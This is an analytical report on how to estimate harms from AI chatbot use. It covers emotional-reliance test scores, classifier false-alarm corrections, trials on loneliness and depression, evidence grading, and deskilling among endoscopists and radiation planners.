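OpenAI also publishes a figure that readers could easily mistake for a prevalence, though it comes from deliberately difficult conversations. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test called "Emotional Reliance not_unsafe", in which a model replies to conversations built around cases that OpenAI's models were handling badly. Another model then checks whether each reply breaks the company's policy on unhealthy dependence. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507, meaning that about half its replies were acceptable. The October version scored 0.976.

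That is a large improvement in the model's replies to hard cases. It does not mean that half of ChatGPT's users had been emotionally reliant, or that the number of reliant users fell by 95%. OpenAI says the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It separately estimated that undesirable replies of this kind had fallen by about 80% in real use, but that figure also measures what ChatGPT wrote, not how many users were reliant on it.

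OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August update, uses a newer version of the test, in which a simulated user keeps talking and adapts to the model's replies. The score is the share of all the model's messages that comply with policy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961, which is not directly comparable with the previous year's 0.976 because the tests differ. The previous default model scored 0.989 on the new test, and OpenAI reports that the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. OpenAI also saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users.

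OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed the measure "safe completion rate" and reported better results on emotional reliance for users under 18. It again warned readers not to treat the scores as estimates of how often such behavior occurs. The test can help a developer see whether an update has made replies worse. In a calculation of harm, it could at most help explain why prevalence had changed, and someone would have to measure prevalence first.

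### False alarms

When a problem is rare, even a very accurate classifier can produce more false alarms than real cases. A classifier's accuracy depends on its sensitivity, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other conversations it does not flag.

If 0.05% of a million conversations involve some problem, there are 500 real cases. A classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would find 450 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,500 conversations, or about 1,000.

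| | Real case | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 998,500 | 998,550 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The measured rate is 0.145%, almost three times the true rate, and only 31% of the flagged conversations are real cases. If the problem did not exist, the classifier would still flag 0.1% of conversations.

An evaluator who knows both properties can undo the error:

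true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives 0.00045 / 0.899, or 0.05%. But the answer depends on knowing the specificity very precisely. An evaluator who believed it was 99.95% instead of 99.9% would get 0.106%, more than double the true rate.

Checking a sample by hand is more reliable. Suppose trained reviewers read 500 of the 1,450 flagged conversations, chosen at random, and judge 155, or 31%, to be real cases. Applying that share to all 1,450 gives about 450 real cases, with a margin of error of roughly 60 either way. Dividing 450 by the sensitivity of 90% adds back the real cases that were never flagged and gives 500.

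Estimating the sensitivity takes more work, because only about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations is a missed case. Reviewers who read a thousand random unflagged conversations would probably find no missed cases. They would do better to sample more heavily from conversations that the classifier nearly flagged, then weight the results to correct for this. At least two people should read each conversation, since reviewers make mistakes too.

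Sharma and colleagues also checked their classifiers, but on a much smaller scale. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, producing 350 labels. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74.29% of the time and came within one level 96.29% of the time. A classifier that called every moderate case severe would still score perfectly on the second measure while badly inflating the severe rate. The sample also included extra severe cases, which was sensible given how rare they are, but the agreement rates therefore do not carry over to ordinary traffic. A sample of 50 is also too small to reveal a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

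The researchers tested the first-stage filter on 5,000 conversations and found that it discarded 11.70% of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, which would make the published rates too low. They suggest that the filter may also reduce false alarms, but did not formally evaluate this. The rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the filter as severe, those errors would account for about 1,100 of them. The published checks don't rule this out, although the real error rate could be far lower. The researchers caution against treating their results as precise estimates.

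OpenAI acknowledges the same problem and compares its task to testing for a rare disease. Counting users instead of messages can make the problem worse. In the invented example with 10,000 users, suppose five of the 150 flagged messages were false alarms, each from a different user with no other flagged messages. The message rate would be almost right, since 97% of the flags would be correct. But if one flagged message is enough to count a user, five of the 15 flagged users would be false alarms, and the true rate among users would be 0.10% instead of 0.15%.

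Heavy users would be more likely to be flagged by mistake. Someone who sends 500 messages a week has ten times as many chances of a false alarm as someone who sends 50, so heavy users would appear to have more problems even if the amount of use made no difference. Before treating such a pattern as a dose-response relation, an evaluator should have reviewers check flagged users separately at each level of use.

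## Testing whether chatbot use causes dependence or lower well-being

If heavy chatbot users are lonelier than light users, the chatbots may have made them lonely, the loneliness may have led to the heavy use, or something else, such as losing a job, may have led to both. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations with randomised trials, surveys that follow the same people over time, and target trial emulation, in which analysts treat observational data as if they came from a trial.

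### What each design can show

A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck, and a later difference between them is probably an effect of the treatment. In a four-week trial, researchers at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether having one was better or worse than not having one.

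More alarmingly, the trial also found that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Participants were not randomly assigned to heavy use, so this apparent dose-response relation may have arisen because people who were already struggling talked to the chatbot for longer. The comparison is therefore no stronger than one from a survey, even though it comes from a randomised trial.

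A follow-up survey can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The second pattern is an example of reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome leads to the supposed cause. Both processes may be real, and the researchers call their analyses exploratory. Even a clear order of events would not prove that one change caused the other, because a divorce between two surveys could increase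 both chatbot use and loneliness.

Target trial emulation starts with a protocol for the trial that analysts would run if they could. *Diet quality and depressive symptoms in older adults*, which uses this method, lists the parts of the protocol: who is eligible, what each group does, how people are assigned to groups, the outcome, the follow-up period, the comparison and the statistical analysis. The analysts then reproduce each part as closely as they can with existing data. They cannot reproduce random assignment, so they weight or adjust the data to make the groups similar in measured characteristics. This does not remove unmeasured differences between frequent AI users and other people.

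*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a survey of US adults. It compared people who used generative AI at least several times a week with people who used it less, using the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that scores depressive symptoms from 0 to 27. At follow-up, the estimated difference was −0.18 points (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59), meaning slightly fewer symptoms among frequent users. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a trial of a therapy app, uses about 3.3 points as the smallest change that matters clinically. If the adjustment worked, frequent use did not cause an average worsening close to that size.

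The study shows little about companionship, however, because it counted AI use for work, school and personal purposes together, so someone who drafted emails with AI every day was a frequent user. The data also cover less than seven months, from June 2024 to January 2025.

### Who was left at the end

Only 3,109 (16%) of the 19,099 people in Perlis and colleagues' first survey returned for the follow-up. The first survey included 2,862 frequent users. If they returned at the same rate as everyone else, only about 470 of them contributed to the result. Weighting can correct for the loss of younger people, for example, but not for the loss of people who stopped answering because they had become depressed, unless something in the earlier data predicted it.

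Attrition, or loss of participants, is also the main weakness of the one-year study of Character.AI users. Zhang and colleagues began with 1,182 people and reached 439 of them, or 37%. Much of the loss was probably unrelated to chatbots, since about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But the people who returned were not typical of the original group, because heavier users were less likely to return and people with lower well-being were more likely to.

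This pattern can create a false link between heavy use and low well-being. Even if heavy use has no effect, when contented heavy users tend to leave the study and unhappy ones stay, the remaining heavy users will be unhappier than average and the chatbot will appear to be the cause. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for earlier use and well-being, and used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and includes it in the analysis. One of the best predictors of returning was the number of tasks a person had already completed on Prolific. The correction works if that number affects who returns but is not otherwise related to later well-being, which is plausible but hard to check.

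Zhang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and that heavier later use was associated with lower well-being. The indirect association between early use and later well-being, through later use, was very small, at −0.03 on a standardised scale. Reverse causation remains possible despite the year-long study, because the researchers measured later use, later contact with people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who became unhappy during the year could have withdrawn from friends and then turned to a chatbot.

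Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The main analysis rightly included them and counted their use as zero. Excluding them would have left only people who had a reason to keep using the chatbots, though the results were similar either way.

### Adding a chatbot, or taking one away

The simplest way to learn whether chatbots affect well-being is to give them to some people and not to others. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. They checked participation with time-stamped screenshots, and 155 people finished. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. The chatbot group did report a stronger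 desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

Before treating this as reassurance, an evaluator should ask how large an effect the trial could have detected. A common rule for a trial with two groups is:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

The formula gives the effect size that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The effect is in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. With groups of 78 and 77 people, it is about 0.45 SD, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect.

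A much larger trial did find harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026), Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov's *Fortune* report, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). Those asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone, but they tended to find the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out or call somebody.

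The researchers planned for 8,000 people to finish the trial and expected to be able to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, according to their trial registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*. A statistically significant effect may therefore be very small for the average person. Participants also knew what they had been asked to do, and someone who expects talking to a machine to be lonely may report their loneliness differently. People are less likely to misjudge how often they eat dinner alone, although the researchers still relied on participants to report it.

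Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Those who stopped for 14 days became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations (SD). If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move someone in the middle of the ranking past about four people in 100. The 14-day group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

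In this trial, 86% of the long-abstention group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. If the control group had also kept 86%, the additional people would have made up about 14% of its respondents. To cancel the effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 SD more than that of the other control respondents, which is possible but unlikely. The trial also probably missed many of the most dependent users, because only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join.

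### Trials that found benefits

Some studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with a companion chatbot. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the chatbot relieved loneliness among people who had been lonelier beforehand, about as well as a conversation with a person did. An ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly, and YouTube, video games and social media did little.

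Tools with a therapeutic purpose have also done well. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, tested an AI intervention meant to support students before they became unwell. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, as expected when students settle in, but faster in the intervention group. That group's sense of belonging also grew, while the control group's stayed fairly flat. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a longer study in which students followed a plan of deep conversations and psychological assessments with the chatbot. They were less lonely after one, three and five months than students who had access to counselling and health education events.

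Without a control group, the researchers in the semester-long trial might have credited the AI with the whole fall in loneliness. In the therapy-app trial, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points among people using the app and by 2.5 points among people using ChatGPT, but comparing those two groups cannot show how many people would have felt better anyway.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia in which 296 first-semester students either chatted with a supportive AI "friend", texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A university that wants to help new students therefore has good reason to pair them with each other.

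### Whether a larger dose does more harm

If a chatbot causes harm, a larger dose would normally cause more harm. This dose-response relation is one of the things epidemiologists look for when they judge causation. But a chatbot's dose could mean how warm it is, how many minutes a person spends with it each day, or how many months they have used it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the warmth of a chatbot. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model that corresponds to relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings and showing interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the model, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They then assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one version, which the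 participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and others discussed British politics. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale and their desire for future AI companionship by almost 6 points. These effects did not keep rising with warmth. Attachment peaked at a setting of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, perhaps because people found the warmest version off-putting. A trial that tested only the two ends of the scale would miss this peak. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 would sit at +0.28. If so, making a typical chatbot somewhat warmer would probably increase attachment,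 but making a very warm one cooler could also increase it.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Because these intervals are narrow, this null result is much more informative than the one from the word-game trial. However, the trial only compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it cannot show how using a chatbot compares with not using one.

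The topic of conversation did make a small difference. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues found that the political group also had better emotional health than people who had only one conversation, while the emotional group had about the same. This suggests that personal conversations lacked a benefit that political ones provided, rather than doing direct harm. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the one-conversation trial, so the two samples may have differed in other ways.

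The evidence on length of use is weaker. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, giving up AI reduced loneliness about equally among people who had used it briefly each day and those who had used it for hours. The reduction was larger among people who had held their accounts for longer. People may slowly make AI part of their routines and ask it for things they would have asked of friends, or early adopters may differ from later ones. None of these trials randomly assigned people to different amounts of daily use, such as ten minutes, one hour or three hours, so evaluators have little basis for estimating the risk to light users.

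### Why the results can all be true

Several of these results seem to conflict, but the studies compared different things.

| Study | What one group did | What the comparison group did | Result for loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | Personal conversation with AI every day | Carried on as usual | Lonelier |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gave up AI assistants for 14 days | Gave them up for one day | Less lonely |
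| Guingrich and Graziano | Chatted with Replika | Played word games | No detectable difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Used a warm chatbot | Used a cold chatbot | No detectable difference |
| UBC | Chatted with an AI "friend" | Texted another student | Only the texting group became less lonely |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Talked to an AI companion | Watched YouTube, played games or used social media | AI companion gave more relief |

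The studies disagree partly because they measured outcomes at different times. De Freitas and colleagues studied the relief a brief conversation can provide, while the French researchers measured people's lives after four weeks. Kirk and colleagues saw both patterns in one trial. Warm chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation more than cold ones did, but that advantage shrank over the month and did not lead to better emotional health. A person can feel better after every conversation and still be no better off, or even worse off, at the end of the month if the conversations replace something more valuable.

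The users also differed. A companion chatbot may help a lonely person but only take up the evening of someone with plenty of friends. Zhao and colleagues studied people with established habits, who gained time and reasons to talk to others when they stopped. In the French trial, researchers asked people to start or increase a kind of use that many would not have chosen. Someone who seeks out a companion chatbot might respond differently from someone told to use one.

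How much a study changes someone's AI use also matters. Ten minutes a day with Replika could hardly displace much of a person's social life, whereas two weeks without any AI assistant changes how someone works, shops and looks things up. An intervention designed to help students make connections also has a different purpose from a product designed to keep people talking.

The French trial and Zhao and colleagues' trial came closest to comparing ordinary AI use with less use, and both suggest that more use means somewhat more loneliness. They deserve more weight on that question than the trials comparing one chatbot with another. The evidence on depression is more mixed. The French trial found more depressive feelings, Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state, and Perlis and colleagues found no difference in symptoms. None of these studies shows that chatbots commonly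 cause a depressive illness.

### What an average can hide

Some users can get worse even when the average effect is near zero. Perlis and colleagues' estimate of −0.18 points would result if one frequent user in ten got worse by 3.3 points, the clinically important amount, and the other nine improved by just under 0.6 points each. If 17% of frequent users got worse by 3.3 points and nobody else changed, the average would be 0.56 points, still below the top of the confidence interval.

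The researchers looked for such differences using causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for combinations of characteristics, such as age and income, for which the effect is unusually large or small. They found no significant evidence of variation. But the method can only find groups that the survey's questions can identify, and 5% of the roughly 470 frequent users is only about 23 people. Perlis and colleagues say that they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

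Kirk and colleagues also looked at individual participants and identified a possible "dependency" profile in people who, over the month, became sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less. About 23% of participants fitted this profile, which describes the direction of two trends and is not a diagnosis. Sadness rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so about 28% would have fitted the profile by chance if the two had moved independently.

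The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. Kirk and colleagues calculated that one extra person would develop the profile for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. For people who had a warm chatbot and also discussed emotional topics, it was one for every 11. Epidemiologists call this figure the number needed to harm, but the harm here is a pattern of ratings over four weeks, and nobody knows how often that pattern leads to lasting dependence.

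This does not prove that a harmed minority exists. To find out, researchers would have to say in advance whom they expect to be vulnerable and recruit enough of them. By the rule given above, detecting an effect of 0.3 SD takes about 350 people split between two groups. If vulnerable people make up 5% of users, a general trial would need about 7,000 participants to include 350 of them. Recruiting vulnerable people directly would require far fewer participants, but assigning them to a product that might harm them would be hard to justify. A trial that helped them cut down, with support for anyone who became distressed, would raise fewer ethical problems.

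### Grading the evidence

The Global Burden of Disease project faces similar disagreements over diet, air pollution and other risks. In 2022 its researchers published a "burden of proof" method in *Nature Medicine*. The method uses a cautious estimate of an effect, near the low end of what the evidence supports, whereas most reviews concentrate on the best estimate.

For each pair of a risk factor and a disease, the analysts gather the available studies and estimate the relative risk at every level of exposure. (A relative risk of 1.3 means that exposed people are 30% more likely to get the disease.) They let the data determine the shape of the curve, so the method could handle a peak in the middle like the one for chatbot warmth, and they adjust for weaknesses in study design. They then calculate an uncertainty interval that includes both sampling error and disagreement between studies.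 For a harmful exposure, they take the curve at the fifth percentile, close to the lower edge of that interval, and average it over the range of exposure that the studies mostly cover. This average determines the number of stars.

| Stars | Cautious estimate of the increase in risk |
|---|---|
| One | None |
| Two | Up to 15% |
| Three | More than 15%, up to 50% |
| Four | More than 50%, up to 85% |
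| Five | More than 85% |

The link between smoking and lung cancer gets five stars. One star means the studies are compatible with no effect, but it does not mean the exposure has been shown to be safe.

At a single level of exposure, the cautious estimate is roughly:

log(cautious relative risk) = log(best estimate) − 1.645 × √(sampling variance + between-study variance)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that several future studies together put the relative risk of depression from daily use of a companion chatbot at 1.30, with a standard error of 0.05 on the log scale. A confidence interval based on sampling error alone would run from about 1.18 to 1.43, which looks like clear evidence of harm. If the true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10, the cautious relative risk is 1.08 and the pair gets two stars, but with a standard deviation of 0.20 it falls to 0.93 and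 the pair gets one star. Adding more studies would not help much if they continued to disagree.

The existing AI studies are not ready for this method, which requires a relative risk for a disease such as depressive disorder. Most of the trials instead report changes in average loneliness or mood. Converting an average change into a relative risk depends on an assumption about who changed. If 10% of people are above some cut-off for illness and everyone's score gets worse by 0.10 SD, the share rises to about 11.9%, a relative risk of 1.19. The relative risk will be different if the same average change comes from a few people getting much worse, and whether that happens is one of the main unknowns.

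The studies would also have to measure exposure in the same way. One records whether people use AI several times a week, another has participants hold a daily personal conversation, and a third varies the model's warmth, so their results cannot be plotted on one curve. Treatments in the main trials lasted two to four weeks, which is too short to learn much about an illness that may take months to develop. The two long surveys with published return rates lost 63% and 84% of their participants.

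If analysts applied the method to today's studies anyway, depression would probably get one star. A higher rating would require several independent teams to find similar effects. Each team would need to record minutes and type of use from devices, follow both users and people who use little or no AI for at least a year, keep most of them in the study, and diagnose depression with a clinical interview.

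## Measuring lost skills and what they cost

Lost skill is easier to test than loneliness because an evaluator can take the AI away and watch the person work. After people have used AI for a period, the evaluator should test them on the task without it and compare them with similar people who never had it. Scores earned with AI don't measure lost skill, since they include the AI's work.

A low score on a test taken without AI can mean that someone never learned the skill, that they learned it and then lost it, or that they can still do the task but give up sooner. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a test from before the AI was introduced, a record of which tasks people attempted, and a repeat test some weeks later, but few studies have all three.

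### Short experiments on learning and persistence

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems. One group had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. Pay did not depend on the score, and people could skip any problem without penalty, so the researchers used skipping as a measure of persistence.

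| Final problems, without AI | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the top row is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with the AI could pass that check by copying. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a pretest before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it at the end, so that both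 groups lost a source of help.

Giving up explains only part of the remaining gap. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group about 83%. The difference in skipping between the groups was not statistically significant. The reading task gives clearer evidence of lower persistence, although in that task the researchers also counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip.

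The gap probably arose because the control group was practising while much of the AI group was not, since adults do not forget fractions in 10 to 15 minutes. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so these differences may partly reflect existing differences between them, although their pretest scores were similar. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

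Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, studied 124 people learning to arrange six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone, then spent 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then worked alone again. One group had no help, while the other two could buy AI hints, at a low or a high price, that each revealed the position of one object. The number of correct placements per minute rose by 1.95 without AI, by 1.66 with expensive hints and by 1.32 with cheap ones.

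Nobody lost a skill here, but the group with cheap hints may have learned less, though the evidence is weak. The difference between 1.95 and 1.32 passed only a lenient test, which chance alone would pass one time in ten. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-hint group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. The "AI" was a simple program that was always right. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for a hint improved more, while the number of hints they bought made no difference. Here too, people chose how long to work alone, so that may not be why they improved.

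### Doctors who already had the skill

To study how skills fade, researchers need people who were good at the task before AI arrived, such as endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies. They search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

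Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some procedures without it. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

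The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest initial rates also fell furthest, as would be expected if those rates had been high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

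Doctors also found adenomas less often with the AI on (25.3%) than before it arrived (28.4%), although this difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower detection rates both with and without the AI, whereas a working AI tool should have made up for at least some lost skill. The data also fit a different explanation from Budzyń and colleagues, who suggest that AI looks good in randomised trials partly because the doctors in the control groups have become worse at working without it.

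In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
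| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. This does not refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any lapse in their attention might have worn off. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest polyps. The trial was also too small to settle the matter, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland.

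The inexperienced doctors' rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared after adjusting for differences between the earlier and later patients. The later patients were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely. The small remaining improvement may have come from ordinary training rather than the AI, since an average of 17 months passed between the two periods. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool arrived, and the doctors with the highest detection rates improved faster. Three years of practice could also explain those results.

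In schools, the design of the tool seems to matter. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which practising maths with GPT-4 lowered high school students' later unaided scores, while a version built to tutor them did less harm. None of these results shows a clear gain in unaided skill, but a tool that gives hints seems more likely to produce one than a tool that gives answers.

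### How a loss goes unnoticed at work

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had adopted AI for planning radiation treatment. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly, but a senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting". One dosimetrist, a specialist who works out radiation plans, used to draft three or four alternatives by hand and now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists in the study said they had become slower at planning without the AI. When staff raised such worries, one administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

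The researchers relied on interviews and observation. They asked a couple of dosimetrists to plan a treatment without AI, which took longer than it used to, but this was an informal exercise rather than a skill test. The study therefore shows that staff believed they were losing skill while the hospital's figures improved, but not how much skill they had lost.

Those figures could not have settled the matter, because they described work done with the AI. Wu and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale, where participants' speed with hints overestimated their speed without them. In a 2025 letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Some of the radiation staff had already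 invented their own exercises. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the AI's plan and the closest guess won a coffee. A hospital could easily record those guesses, though they would measure agreement with the AI, not the quality of anyone's judgment.

### From a missed adenoma to a later cancer

Because lost skill has no disability weight of its own, the evaluator has to estimate how often the skill will be needed and what happens to patients when it is missing:

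expected loss = number of tasks × chance that AI is absent or wrong × drop in unaided performance × harm per failure

The probability to use for colonoscopy is the share of procedures done without AI. The detection rate with AI already reflects the adenomas that both the tool and the doctor missed, so adding a separate probability that the AI is wrong would count those misses twice.

Estimating the harm per failure requires studies that link detection rates to later cancers. The review *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* reports that in a large Californian health system, each additional percentage point of detection was associated with about 3% fewer cancers after colonoscopy. In *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk* (2025), Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues followed 485,615 Polish screening patients and found about 27 cancers per 100,000 patients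 a year at a detection rate of 26%. That is about 270 cancers over ten years, and 3% of 270 is about eight. Among 100,000 patients, a drop of one percentage point in detection means doctors miss adenomas in 1,000 more patients, so every 1,000 such patients would have about eight extra cancers over ten years.

Suppose the AI is off in 20% of 100,000 procedures, a share chosen only for illustration. If the Polish fall of 6.0 points in detection is real and due to AI, doctors miss adenomas in 100,000 × 0.20 × 0.06 = 1,200 more patients, which leads to about 10 extra cancers. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. At that rate, doctors using AI in the other 80,000 procedures find adenomas in 80,000 × 0.081 = 6,480 more patients, which leads to about 52 fewer cancers. On balance, the AI prevents about 42 cancers. To express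 this in DALYs, an evaluator can multiply by the healthy years lost to an average case.

### When the net effect turns negative

If *g* is the gain in detection with the AI on and *d* is the drop with it off, both compared with the doctors' original rate, the gains and losses cancel when:

share of procedures without AI = *g* / (*g* + *d*)

If the number of cancers per missed patient is the same on both sides, it cancels out. The answer then depends mainly on which studies the evaluator believes.

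| Assumption | Change with AI on | Change with AI off | Net harm if AI is off in more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials measured the gain over doctors' original rate | +8.1 points | −6.0 points | 57% of procedures |
| Control groups in the trials had already fallen by 6.0 points | +2.1 points | −6.0 points | 26% of procedures |
| AI caused all the changes seen in Poland | −3.1 points | −6.0 points | Harmful at any share |
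| Skill does not fall | +8.1 points | 0 | Never harmful |

The third row is the least believable, because it attributes even the lower detection rate during AI use to the AI. An evaluator who accepts the Polish fall as a loss of skill should report a range of 26% to 57%, while one who thinks the suspended screening programme explains it should use the bottom row. The gain is also uncertain. In a reply published with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers point out that many observational studies found no benefit from AI in ordinary practice. If the gain were zero and the fall real, any procedure done without AI would make the net effect harmful.

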